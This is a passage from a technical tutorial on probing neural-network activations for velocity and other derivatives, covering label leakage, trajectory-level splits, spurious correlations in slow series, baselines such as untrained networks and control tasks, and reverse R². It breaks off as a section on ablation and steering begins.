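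A centred difference, (x_{t+1} − x_{t−1})/2Δ, removes the half-step lag but uses a sample that the network hasn't received yet. Suppose a ball's position, sampled every 0.1 seconds, is 2.0 metres, then 1.9, then 2.2 after a bat hits it. Just before the hit, its velocity is −1 metre per second, but the centred difference at the 1.9-metre sample is (2.2 − 2.0)/0.2 = +1. A probe that reads the velocity correctly therefore gets a large error. If the network's input shows the bat approaching, a probe can score better by reading the network's prediction of the hit.

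Centred labels therefore favour networks that forecast well, because a probe can combine the network's forecast of the next position with a stored copy of the previous one. They also limit the score when the data are noisy, because the network cannot predict the noise in the next sample. For the same sine wave, the maximum score is about 0.90.

Smoothing uses samples from further in the future. A Savitzky–Golay filter fits a polynomial to a sliding window of samples and takes the polynomial's slope at the middle of the window. *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019) used a window of 35 samples, so each estimate depended on 17 later ones. A Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from a model of the motion, uses only past and present samples. Komarov and colleagues explain that a Kalman smoother adds a second pass, backwards through the data, to refine each estimate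 using later samples. Stopping after the first pass keeps future samples out of the label but leaves larger errors.

If the motion is smooth, using future samples in the label does little harm, and a good smoother may give the closest available estimate of the true velocity. Refitting the probe with a label computed only from past samples will show how much the choice matters. It usually matters more for acceleration, where *Discovery of Physics from Data* found larger relative errors than for velocity. The paper also found that plain centred differences gave better velocities than smoothed ones on fairly clean data.

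### Holding back whole trajectories

Suppose a researcher pools the time steps from every trajectory and picks a random 80% for training. Excluding steps at the ends of a trajectory, 96% of the test steps then have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. For the noise-free sine wave, neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.995, so the test set is nearly a copy of the training set. If the activations also contain something that identifies the trajectory, such as the background of a video, the probe can learn each trajectory's velocities at the training steps and repeat them for the test steps in between.

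The remedy is to put each trajectory entirely in either the training set or the test set. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider split their data by complete episode, with 80% for training. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) studied a language model that answers customers' requests by calling software tools. They probed for whether the output of one call supplies an input to a later one, and held out one trajectory at a time because finer splits leak context from the rest of the trajectory.

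Counting each time step as an independent example also overstates the amount of data. Martini and colleagues had 1,200 videos of 60 frames each, or 72,000 frames. Their estimate of how much information the past contains about the future grew with the number of videos as they would expect if each starting condition, rather than each pair of frames, were one independent example.

### Slow series that match by chance

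When there is only one long recording, there are no other trajectories to hold out, and a high R² can easily arise by chance. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule pointed out that mortality rates correlated with the share of marriages performed by the Church of England, and called such results "nonsense correlations". The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a more recent demonstration, in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

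This happens because a slow series has few independent ups and downs. If two unrelated series each drift upward once during a recording, they correlate strongly, no matter how often they are sampled. The extreme case is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated pairs of unrelated walks with 2,000 steps, and 39.7% of the pairs had a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, report that as the walks get longer, the average squared correlation approaches about 0.24, whereas for independent samples it would approach 0.

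A probe may have hundreds of inputs, one for each unit in a hidden layer, and this makes the problem worse. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) regressed one random walk of length 50 on other, unrelated ones. With one unrelated walk, the average R² (corrected for the number of inputs) was 0.26, and a standard test at the 5% level wrongly found a relationship in 76% of runs. With five, the figures rose to 0.59 and 96%.

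Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression on part of the data and tests it on the rest, doesn't reliably fix this. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated 10 slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and used linear regression to predict an unrelated, slowly drifting behaviour. Over 1,000 simulations, the neurons appeared to improve the predictions this often:

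| How Harris chose the test data | False positives |
|---|---|
| Random time points | 100% |
| Blocks of consecutive trials | 92% |
| Always later than the training data | 61% |

Harris counts a relationship between two time series as real only if it holds across repeats of the experiment, with the same weights each time. A probe that scores well on new trajectories meets most of this requirement, because chance matches in one trajectory don't recur in the next.

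Testing a probe on new trajectories can still fail if every trajectory follows the same schedule. If every ball falls from rest, velocity is −gt in every trajectory, and a probe that reads only the time step scores 1 on any new one. The researcher can catch this with trial swaps, which pair the activations from one trajectory with the velocities from another and refit the probe, repeating this for many pairings. The original pairing must score higher than the swapped ones, which it can't for the dropped balls because every trajectory has the same velocities. Harris found that swapping whole sessions gave the correct rate of false positives. The method needs at least five trajectories, which have 120 possible pairings, and the trajectories must come from the same conditions.

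A simulator allows an even better version, which Harris calls the pseudosession method. The experimenter runs the simulator again with fresh random settings, uses the new velocities as targets for the old activations, and measures how well the probe predicts them. This works even with a single original recording, as long as the random process that produced its velocities is known and doesn't depend on the network.

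Shuffling individual time points destroys the slow drift that causes the problem, so it is not a substitute. Zhu and Xie tested this kind of shuffling on unrelated random walks, using a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships. At the 5% level, the test gave false positives in 94% of runs with 100 steps and in every run with 500 or more.

Phase-randomised surrogates are meant to preserve the drift. The researcher splits a series into sine waves with a Fourier transform, gives each wave a random phase, and adds them up again. The new series has the same mix of frequencies, but its peaks and troughs fall at different times. Harris still found too many false positives, because the method forces the end of the series to meet its beginning. Real drifting series don't do this, so the surrogate scores set too low a threshold.

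When a series keeps returning to its average, the researcher can instead correct the number of samples. Suppose neighbouring values have a correlation of φ₁ in one series and φ₂ in the other, and that the correlation fades by the same factor with each further step. A formula that Granger and Newbold quote for the variance of the correlation between two such series implies an effective sample size of

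n_eff = n(1 − φ₁φ₂)/(1 + φ₁φ₂)

With φ₁ = φ₂ = 0.99, a thousand time steps carry about as much information as ten independent ones. The correlation between unrelated series then has a standard deviation of roughly 0.3, instead of the 0.03 from a naive calculation. More data helps in this case. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) notes that the correlation between such series approaches a normal distribution around 0 as the series get longer. For random walks, φ is 1, so the formula gives 0 and no amount of data is enough.

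Granger and Newbold recommend working with changes from one step to the next as well as with the values themselves. In their simulations, using changes brought the average R² for unrelated random walks down to about 0. They also recommend looking at the residuals, the errors left after the fit. The Durbin–Watson statistic is about 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when they drift. The most extreme equation they had seen had an R² of 0.99 and a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.093.

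### A high R² from average speeds

Suppose three balls roll down gentle slopes, each speeding up slightly. Their velocities, in metres per second, are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for the first ball, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 for the second, and 8.9, 9.0 and 9.1 for the third. One probe always outputs the ball's average velocity, which is 1, 5 or 9. Another gets the averages right but reverses the changes, so its outputs for the first ball are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9.

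| Probe | Pooled R² | R² within trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the average speed | 0.9994 | 0 |
| Has every ball slowing down | 0.9975 | −3 |

The pooled R² compares the probe's errors with the spread of all nine velocities around their mean of 5, and nearly all of that spread is between balls. In general, a probe that outputs only each trajectory's average velocity has a pooled R² of B/(B + W), where B is the variance between trajectories and W is the average variance within them. The within-trajectory R² is calculated in the usual way after subtracting each trajectory's own average from its true velocities and from the probe's predictions.

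Holding out whole trajectories doesn't prevent this, because average speed may correlate with something visible in a single frame. If the heavy balls are both larger and slower, a probe can infer their average speed from their size. Sun and Kazakov found a milder version of this effect with a probe for links between tool calls. They measured the chance that the probe ranks a random linked pair of calls above a random unlinked pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.869 overall, but 0.774 when they compared only pairs that used the same two tools.

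Pooled R² is a reasonable measure if the claim is that the network distinguishes fast balls from slow ones, but it can be misleading if the claim is that the network tracks velocity from moment to moment. The within-trajectory R² is the one to report for that second claim. For the dropped balls, where the schedule is the problem, comparing different trajectories at the same time step makes more sense. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider group their data this way when they score a network's forecasts of its own internal states.

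Averaging R² over directions can also hide a failure. If horizontal velocity has 99 times the variance of vertical velocity, a probe that predicts horizontal velocity perfectly but has an R² of 0 for vertical velocity still has a variance-weighted R² of 0.99.

### What the activations add

The best linear filter shows what the inputs alone can give, so a natural next step is to ask how much the activations improve on it. Fit one regression on the inputs and another on the inputs and activations together, and score both on the same held-out trajectories:

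ΔR² = R²(inputs and activations) − R²(inputs)

This is incremental R². Dividing it by 1 − R²(inputs) gives the share of the remaining error that the activations remove.

In the rolling-ball example, a regression on five noisy positions had an R² of 0.976. Suppose adding the activations raises this to 0.991. ΔR² is only 0.015, but the remaining error has fallen by about 63% (0.015/0.024). If the balls rolled at only a few fixed speeds, a network could achieve this by rounding its noisy estimate to the nearest one. If the velocities and noise were Gaussian, no function of those five positions could improve on the regression, so the gain would suggest that the network had received something the regression hadn't, such as earlier frames.

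The input regression should therefore include the whole window that reaches the layer, along with the time step and any fixed properties of the object. If it included only the current position, it would explain none of the variance in velocity for the noise-free sine wave, and a layer that merely stored one earlier sample would get a ΔR² of 1.

Sun and Kazakov use the same idea, which they call conditional probing. A baseline that used only the order of the tool calls scored 0.792, and adding the activations raised this to 0.869, an improvement of 0.0775 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.127). When they added the tool names to the baseline, its score rose to 0.823 and the improvement shrank to 0.041, so an improvement over a weak baseline is less convincing evidence that the activations add information.

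On held-out data, the increment can be negative, because thousands of uninformative activations make the regression worse. Ridge regression limits this effect, but its penalty also changes the probe's direction, which matters for interventions. An increment of 0 means that the activations are redundant given the inputs, but the network may still represent the quantity and use it.

### Probes that compute the derivative themselves

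A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can do much of the work that the researcher means to credit to the network. Take the sine waves with two possible frequencies, and suppose the probe receives three raw samples. From these it can find the frequency, since

cos ωΔ = (x_t + x_{t−2})/(2x_{t−1})

unless x_{t−1} is 0. It can then put the frequency into the exact formula for velocity. No linear probe on three samples can do this for both frequencies, but a flexible nonlinear one can come very close, with no network in between.

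In a similar case, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the state of a simulated pole balancing on a cart, using a nonlinear function that lost no information. A linear probe for the state did poorly, while the R² of a nonlinear probe stayed at 1. The scrambling had computed nothing useful, so the perfect score was evidence only that the information was still there. They wanted to know whether their trained networks contained such information, so a nonlinear probe was a sensible choice. It would be a poor choice for showing that a network had put velocity into a form that a linear probe can read.

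Martini and colleagues kept their probes simple for this reason, using a small neural network and a linear readout on top of a fixed random nonlinear expansion. They call the second probe linear, but it isn't linear in the activations of the network being probed. Running the same probe on the raw input would show how much of the score comes from the probe. Sun and Kazakov's linear probe scored 0.869 and their neural network probe scored 0.866, so the extra flexibility didn't improve the score.

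Linear probes can overfit too. With p irrelevant activations and n independent training examples, the average R² on the training data is p/(n − 1). For example, 50 irrelevant activations and 201 examples give an average R² of 0.25. Slowly varying series give a higher value because their effective n is smaller.

### The best of many layers

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one, which inflates the result. Suppose a network has 32 layers, each with a true R² of 0.90, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best layer will score about 0.94 on average. If no layer has any relationship to velocity and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%. Real layers have similar activations, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

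Sun and Kazakov fitted separate probes to seven layers of their network. The probes from layer 14 onwards all scored between 0.855 and 0.875, with the highest score at layer 41. Their main probe, which averaged activations over all seven layers, had a 95% interval of 0.801 to 0.930. Differences of a hundredth or two between layers are therefore weak evidence that one layer matters more than another.

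A safe procedure uses three separate sets of trajectories: one to fit the probes, one to choose the layer, penalty and type of probe, and one to score the chosen probe once. Each trial swap needs its own full search for the best layer. The choice of training run can also bias the score. Martini and colleagues trained each network from ten random starts and reported the run that did best on the test set by their measure of predictive information. They did this to exclude failed runs, and their figures also show the other nine. But the probe errors they highlight come from the chosen run and the same test videos, so those errors may be somewhat too low.

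### Symptoms of each error

| Error | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Label shares noise with the input | The score falls sharply against velocities from a simulator or a separate sensor |
| Label contains future samples | Errors cluster just before collisions, and giving the probe the next sample raises the score |
| Time steps split at random | Copying the label of the most similar training step works almost as well as the probe |
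| Slow series match by chance | Residuals drift, and the best weights differ from one trajectory to the next |
| All trajectories share a schedule | The time step alone predicts velocity, and swapped trajectories score just as well |
| Pooled R² reflects average speeds | A plot of predicted against true velocity shows one clump per trajectory, with no upward slope inside the clumps |
| Baseline leaves out some inputs | ΔR² shrinks as the regression gets a longer window |
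| Probe computes the derivative | A nonlinear probe far outscores a linear one, and does as well on the raw input |
| Best layer chosen on the test set | The winning layer changes with a different split, or its score drops on new trajectories |

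## Comparing the probe with the input, shuffled labels and untrained networks

Suppose the ball researcher has avoided all of these mistakes. The velocities come from a simulator, the test trajectories are new, and the probe still has an R² of 0.99. To find out how much of that is due to training, the researcher needs other scores to compare it with. Each of the usual baselines changes one part of the experiment and keeps the rest:

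| Baseline | What changes | What beating it rules out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input regression | The probe gets the raw input instead of activations | The quantity was just as easy to read from the input | Random nonlinear layers might do as well |
| Shuffled labels | Each activation gets another example's velocity | The probe is only fitting noise | Where the information came from |
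| Control task | Random targets that follow a fixed rule replace the velocities | The probe is only memorising | Some activations make memorising easier |
| Random projection | Random weighted sums of the input replace the layer | Any linear layer of that width would do as well | Nonlinear features that random layers create |
| Untrained network | Random weights replace the trained ones | The architecture and the input explain the score | Whether the network uses the quantity |

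### Regression on the input

For velocity and acceleration, the right input regression is the best linear filter. For nonlinear quantities, it is fairer to give the regression the features an expert would compute by hand. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) did this for six large networks trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Its baseline applied the same linear classifier used as the probe to the signal's power in five frequency bands. This baseline beat all six networks at recognising emotions, and none of them beat it on two tests of identifying which movement a person was imagining.

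Whether a probe outperforms a regression on the input can depend on the test data. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules from known chemical reactions. Their main target was a standard score for drug-likeness. A regression on hand-computed chemical features had an R² of 0.612, and the probe had 0.586. They then tested both on molecules whose core structures were absent from the training data. The regression's R² fell to 0.568, while the probe's hardly changed and was now the higher of the two. For a derivative, the equivalent would be to test both on new speeds or frequencies.

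### Shuffled labels

To run this baseline, the researcher randomly reassigns the velocities among the training examples, refits the probe, and scores it on test data with the true velocities. R² should be about 0 or below, and it can be well below 0 because a probe fitted to noise predicts worse than the mean does. With 50 normally distributed activations, 201 independent examples and no penalty on the weights, R² averages about −0.34.

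*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed language models for geography, repeated the shuffle ten times and combined the two errors into one score:

probe error reduction = 1 − (probe's error)/(error with shuffled labels)

If the error is the mean squared error and the shuffled probe does exactly as well as predicting the mean, this score equals R². If the shuffled probe overfits, the score makes the real probe look better than it is. In the example with 50 activations, a probe with an R² of 0.90 would score 1 − 0.10/1.34 = 0.925.

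Shuffled labels are a weak control, because a regression on the ball's raw positions easily beats them, and so does a probe on most untrained networks. In SynFlowNet, classifiers fitted to random labels scored between 0.49 and 0.52, where guessing scores 0.5, and classifiers fitted to the real labels all scored above 0.92. The real scores therefore weren't the result of memorising, but this comparison doesn't show whether training contributed to them.

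Shuffling is more useful for flexible probes, which can memorise more. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) probed robot-control networks for the fraction of task time remaining. It widened the probe step by step and compared the gains on true and shuffled labels. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fitted their shuffled-label probe to the simulator's true state instead of a network's activations, which gave all their networks the same reference point. For slowly varying series, shuffling single time steps is still the wrong test, and swapping whole trajectories is better.

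### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know whether a probe finds grammar in a network's activations or learns the grammar itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and recalling its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

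| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have almost the same accuracy on the real tags, but the nonlinear probe can also reach 92.8% on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% on the real ones is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's accuracy.

To build a control task for moving balls, we need to assign random values to something other than words. It must appear in both the training and test data, because a probe can't learn a random value for something absent from the training data. This rules out individual trajectories if the researcher holds out whole trajectories for testing, but time steps work. We can give every ball the same random "velocity" at step 1, another at step 2, and so on. A probe can only learn these values by reading the time step from the activations.

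*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a control like this when probing hidden states along a language model's chain of reasoning to predict whether transplanting them would succeed. Transplants from early positions succeeded more often than those from late ones. One control gave every position its own random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat the within-position shuffle, by an average of 0.284 in one language model and 0.263 in another.

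The within-position shuffle is the more useful of the two for derivatives. For the balls dropped from rest, it leaves the labels unchanged, so a probe that reads only the time step has a selectivity of 0.

A weakness of control tasks is that the activations, and not only the probe, can raise accuracy on random tags if they make a word's identity easy to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives this explanation for the low selectivity of its own method, which gets labels from a language model through a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This was the lowest selectivity in the comparison, although another test in the same paper supported the opposite conclusion. Hewitt and Liang had found something similar. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against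 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Hewitt and Liang presented control tasks as a complement to random networks rather than a replacement.

### Random projections

A random projection replaces a layer's units with the same number of random weighted sums of the input. If there are at least as many sums as inputs, this baseline adds nothing to the input regression, because a linear probe can almost always undo the mixing. The baseline is useful when the layer is narrower than the input. If the n inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances and the target is a fixed weighted sum of them, k random sums recover the target with an average R² of k/n, so 20 sums of 100 inputs give 0.2. If a trained 20-unit layer gives 0.9, training has kept this quantity at the expense of others. Real inputs are usually correlated, which tends to raise the baseline, so computing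 it is better than assuming k/n.

Another option is to rotate the activations randomly, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists among the possible baselines for interpretability methods. This is useful for testing claims about single units. If one unit alone predicts velocity with an R² of 0.95, but single units do almost as well after random rotations, that unit isn't special. Rotation can't test the R² of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate too, leaving its predictions unchanged. The same is true of ridge regression, since its penalty depends only on the length of the weight vector.

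### Why untrained networks decode so much

Untrained networks often score highly for velocity, partly because random weights usually preserve the input window, as the linear proof showed. A result about random features explains why they can also score highly for nonlinear quantities.

Suppose we can write the quantity as an average over all the random units that a layer might contain, each multiplied by a suitable coefficient. A layer with d units contains a random sample of them, so a probe can estimate the full average with an expected squared error of at most a constant divided by d.

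The version in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, by Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, guarantees a total mean squared error of at most ε for k quantities, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the layer has width

d ≥ kK²S²/(εδ)

Here K is the largest value that a unit can take. S measures how large the coefficients must be, and is larger for quantities that depend on the input in more complicated ways. For one quantity with K = 1, S = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a width of 8,000. This width is enough for the guarantee, but often far more than necessary. The theorem doesn't cover quantities that can't be written as such an average, and for some that can, S is so large that the guarantee is useless in practice.

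Kutluozen and colleagues checked the prediction in the simulation mentioned earlier, where random networks reached an R² of about 1 at a width of roughly 100. They used cosines with random frequencies and phases to turn two random coordinates between −1 and 1 into 256 numbers, and fed these into a network with two layers of weights. At larger widths, linear probes for the coordinates scored about the same on random networks as on networks trained to output the coordinates. But the cosines are also random features, so a regression on the input would probably have scored highly too.

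### What untrained networks score in practice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. Fit the same probe to B random networks, count how many score at least as high as the trained one, and compute

p = (1 + count)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.0099. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but using more makes it more sensitive.

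The paper applies this to the language model BERT, with 100 random reinitialisations. It first tested whether probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT were much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random networks, although those on later layers came closer. For part of speech, probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks, but by much less than they beat the baseline of always answering with the most common tag. A random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, so a probe can learn which words are usually nouns.

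The third experiment probed Pythia-160M, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the 100 random networks kept the trained word embeddings, and only the layers above them were randomised. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last random layer. The trained network's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations higher than the random ones. That gap is so large partly because the random networks' scores vary little, and the paper describes the improvement in R² itself as slight.

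Random layers can lose information, so this baseline can be easier to beat than the input. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would have beaten the random layers but done worse than the embeddings. Kutluozen and colleagues found a clear example when they probed DINOv3, a vision network, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The trained network scored 0.91, well above an untrained copy (0.66) but below small versions of the images probed without any network (0.995).

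Training SynFlowNet made almost no difference to the probe results. A S and colleagues ran the same 32,054 molecules through an untrained copy of the network and repeated their probes. The R² for drug-likeness was 0.586 in the trained network and 0.581 in the untrained one. Across the 11 properties, the largest gain from training was 0.036, for the molecule's flexibility, and the untrained network did slightly better for size. The network's input already describes the atoms and bonds, from which these properties can be calculated.

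That study used only one random network, which is reasonable when the gap is 0.005 and the conclusion is that there was no gain. One network would be a poor basis for claiming a small gain. Jeon and colleagues found that two random draws of the same EEG network differed by 0.030 on average, and by up to 0.115. If the scores are roughly normal, that average difference implies a standard deviation of about 0.027, so the average of ten draws would have a standard error of about 0.008.

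In their comparison, the untrained network equalled or beat the trained one in 3 of 6 cases each for sleep stages and emotions, 2 of 5 for imagined movements within one person, and 1 of 6 for brief responses to a stimulus. The gains from training in the other five stimulus cases ranged from 0.032 to 0.065, so a single random draw wouldn't have been enough to establish the smaller ones. The largest gain was 0.135, for one network on sleep stages.

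Untrained networks are also useful for checking claims about layers. In one of the EEG networks, an early layer scored 0.202 higher than the output layer. The random copy had nearly the same profile, so the difference came from the architecture rather than from training.

### Which random weights?

When the probe is a ridge regression, the scale of the activations affects the comparison with an untrained network. In Kutluozen and colleagues' experiments, the untrained networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained ones'. With 20 times less variance, a probe needs weights about 4.5 times larger to make the same predictions. Ridge regression penalises squared weights, so the same penalty setting is in effect 20 times stronger for the untrained network. With a fixed penalty, untrained DINOv3 scored 0.33 and trained DINOv3 scored 0.88. Choosing the penalty separately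 for each network by cross-validation raised the scores to 0.66 and 0.91, which cut the gap by more than half, from 0.55 to 0.25.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with several kinds of random weights. A sparse autoencoder re-describes an activation using a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use these autoencoders to look for meaningful features without choosing a target in advance. In this study, another language model described each feature and then used the description to predict where the feature was active. In many settings, the descriptions predicted feature activity about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

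On several measures, networks with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights were closer to the trained network than the same network was before training. This makes matched random weights the stricter baseline. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time it appeared, so the scores seem to depend on regularities in the text that random layers preserve. The trained and random networks did differ on one simple measure, the range of words that each feature responded to. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random ones they still responded to only one or a few.

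An analysis tool can also do well when part of it is random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with half their weights frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones on a probing test that combined several features. So a researcher who finds a "velocity feature" with a sparse autoencoder needs the same baselines as one who fits a probe.

A flexible probe can also shrink the gap between trained and random networks. In *RigidBench* (2026), which tests video generators, the gap was smaller with a nonlinear probe than with a linear one.

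### When training clearly matters

*The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) has a strong positive result, and for a task that depends on change over time. It studied a model of the fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of a real fly's neurons. The task was to tell altered video from real video using the model's responses. One alteration left the statistics of single frames as they were, so only changes between frames could give it away. The study measured the chance of ranking a random altered clip above a random real one:

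| | Score | Strength of slow motion needed for a score of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trained models | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| Brightness values, no model | 0.56 | 6.0 |
| 5 untrained models | 0.54 | 8.2 |

The 95% interval for the gap between trained and untrained models was 0.16 to 0.24. The trained models also scored 0.17 higher than the brightness values, so training did more than preserve what was already easy to read from the input. On stronger versions of another alteration, the brightness values reached 0.84 while the untrained models never scored above 0.63, so a comparison with only the untrained models would have exaggerated the benefit of training there.

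Training can also matter for some quantities and not others in the same network. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3 for 15 properties of a cartoon face. Probes on the untrained network recovered the face's position, size and skin colour with an R² above 0.85, about as well as probes on the trained one. For eye colour and the shape and placement of the eyes and mouth, R² was never above 0.23 in the untrained network but ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in the trained one. Large features change many pixels, so probes can still recover them after random layers, but mostly can't recover small ones. For the same reason, a probe on an untrained video network might recover the velocity of a large ball quite well but not that of a small one.

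### Comparing networks with the same R²

A probe looks for one good direction in the activations and ignores the rest. A reverse probe runs the regression the other way, from the quantity z to the whole activation h, and asks how much of the activation's variance the quantity explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − μ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

where E is the average over examples, and the regression chooses W and μ.

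The sine wave shows how different the two directions can be. With ω = 1 and samples 0.1 seconds apart, an ordinary probe recovers velocity with an R² of 1 from a layer that copies the last two positions. The layer's reverse R² is sin²(0.1)/2, or about 0.005, because almost all of its variance comes from position. The probe also has an R² of 1 on a layer that stores the latest position in one unit and velocity in another, so it can't distinguish the two layers. The second layer's reverse R² is 0.5.

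The second layer could not have scored higher than 0.5 unless velocity accounted for more of its variance. In general, r independent quantities can explain at most the share of an activation's variance that lies along its r largest principal components, the directions in which it varies most. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest dividing the reverse R² by this ceiling. The layer that stores velocity then scores 1, while the layer that copies positions still scores about 0.005.

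In their simulation with two coordinates, random networks had a reverse R² of about 0.2, even when the ordinary R² was about 1. Networks trained to output the coordinates reached 0.99 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, and 0.78 without it. All had an ordinary R² of 1.000 at a width of 1,024. Their explanation is that reading a quantity from a direction with little variance requires large output weights, so penalising large weights during training leads the network to give the quantity more of the variance.

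Two more measures ask where the quantity sits and whether the probe still works elsewhere. Spectral concentration takes the r largest principal components, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each that the r quantities explain linearly. It is near 1 if the network's main directions of variation are linear functions of the quantities. The transfer test fits a probe under one condition and scores it under another. For the drawn scenes, the other condition was a different drawing style with the same layout:

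| Trained / untrained | DINOv3-B/16 | CLIP-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the probe | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Reverse R² | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.325 / 0.220 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.40 / 0.35 |
| Correlation in the other style | 0.46 / 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The reverse R² shows a larger relative gap than the probe does in every column. In ResNet-50 it favours the trained network even though the ordinary probe doesn't. Transfer is less consistent, since the untrained CLIP did almost as well as the trained one and the untrained ResNet-50 did better. (The paper leaves ResNet-50 out of its counts because the untrained version has uncalibrated normalisation layers.)

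The reverse R² can also be higher for an untrained network than for a trained one. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple images of a single room, trained and untrained DINOv3 had the same ordinary R² of 0.96, but the reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained network and 0.67 for the untrained one. Raw pixels scored 0.84. When the chosen quantities account for most of what changes in the input, any representation that stays close to the input scores highly. A network that receives velocity as an input could get a high reverse R² for velocity for the same reason.

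Reverse R² also depends on the scale of the units. Multiplying a network's velocity unit by 0.01 and the matching output weight by 100 leaves the outputs the same but lowers the reverse R² almost to 0. So a low reverse R² can't show that a quantity is unimportant.

For derivatives, transfer is often the easiest of these tests to interpret. Suppose we fit a probe for acceleration on sine waves with ω = 1, where acceleration is −x. A probe that just multiplies position by −1 gets an R² of 1. On waves with ω = 2, the true acceleration is −4x but the probe still predicts −x, so its R² falls to 1 − 9/16 = 0.44. On waves with ω = 0.5, its R² is −8. A probe that reads the actual acceleration still has an R² of 1 at both new frequencies.

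The transfer test is less informative for velocity when samples are closely spaced, because subtracting one position from the next works at almost any frequency. A probe that subtracts positions the network has copied from its input will pass the test, even though the probe is doing the subtraction.

### What follows from a match or a win

If the untrained network does as well as the trained one, it is tempting to conclude that the trained network has no interest in the derivative. That doesn't follow. Take the layer of two arbitrary units from earlier:

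h₁ = x_t + 2x_{t−1}
h₂ = 3x_t − x_{t−1}

We can freeze these weights and train only the output to predict the ball's next position. At constant velocity, the correct prediction is 2x_t − x_{t−1}, which the network can produce as (5h₂ − h₁)/7. For example, if the last two positions are 3 and 5, the output is 7.

A probe for velocity on this layer must score the same before and after training, because training doesn't change the layer. Yet raising the internal velocity by 1 metre per time step, while keeping the latest position the same, lowers h₁ by 2 and raises h₂ by 1, and the output rises from 7 to 8, as it should. So the network uses the velocity that its random layer preserved, which is the arrangement that reservoir computing depends on.

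A S and colleagues write that training "obviously did something", since the trained SynFlowNet designs good molecules and the untrained one can't. Their probes didn't measure that change. If a probe's scores on the trained and untrained networks match, they aren't evidence that training created the representation.

A probe can also beat every baseline when the network doesn't use the quantity it finds. Suppose a network has two outputs, one for a ball's next position and one for its kinetic energy, and training gives it hidden units that compute the square of the velocity. Velocities in both directions are equally common, so a linear regression on the raw positions scores about 0 for energy, and so does a probe on an untrained linear layer. A probe on the trained layer scores 1. Deleting the energy output doesn't change the hidden layer, so its probe still beats both baselines by the same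 margin, but the remaining output can predict the next position without using the squared-velocity units.

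## Changing the decoded derivative and nothing else

Since no baseline can show whether the network uses velocity, the researcher has to intervene. But an edit meant for velocity often changes position too, and almost any network that predicts motion uses position.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

The three common ways to edit an activation all need a direction u, a vector with one entry per unit, scaled to length 1. The usual choice is the probe's weight vector w divided by its length. In the formulas below, h′ is the edited activation.

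Ablation removes whatever h contains along the direction:

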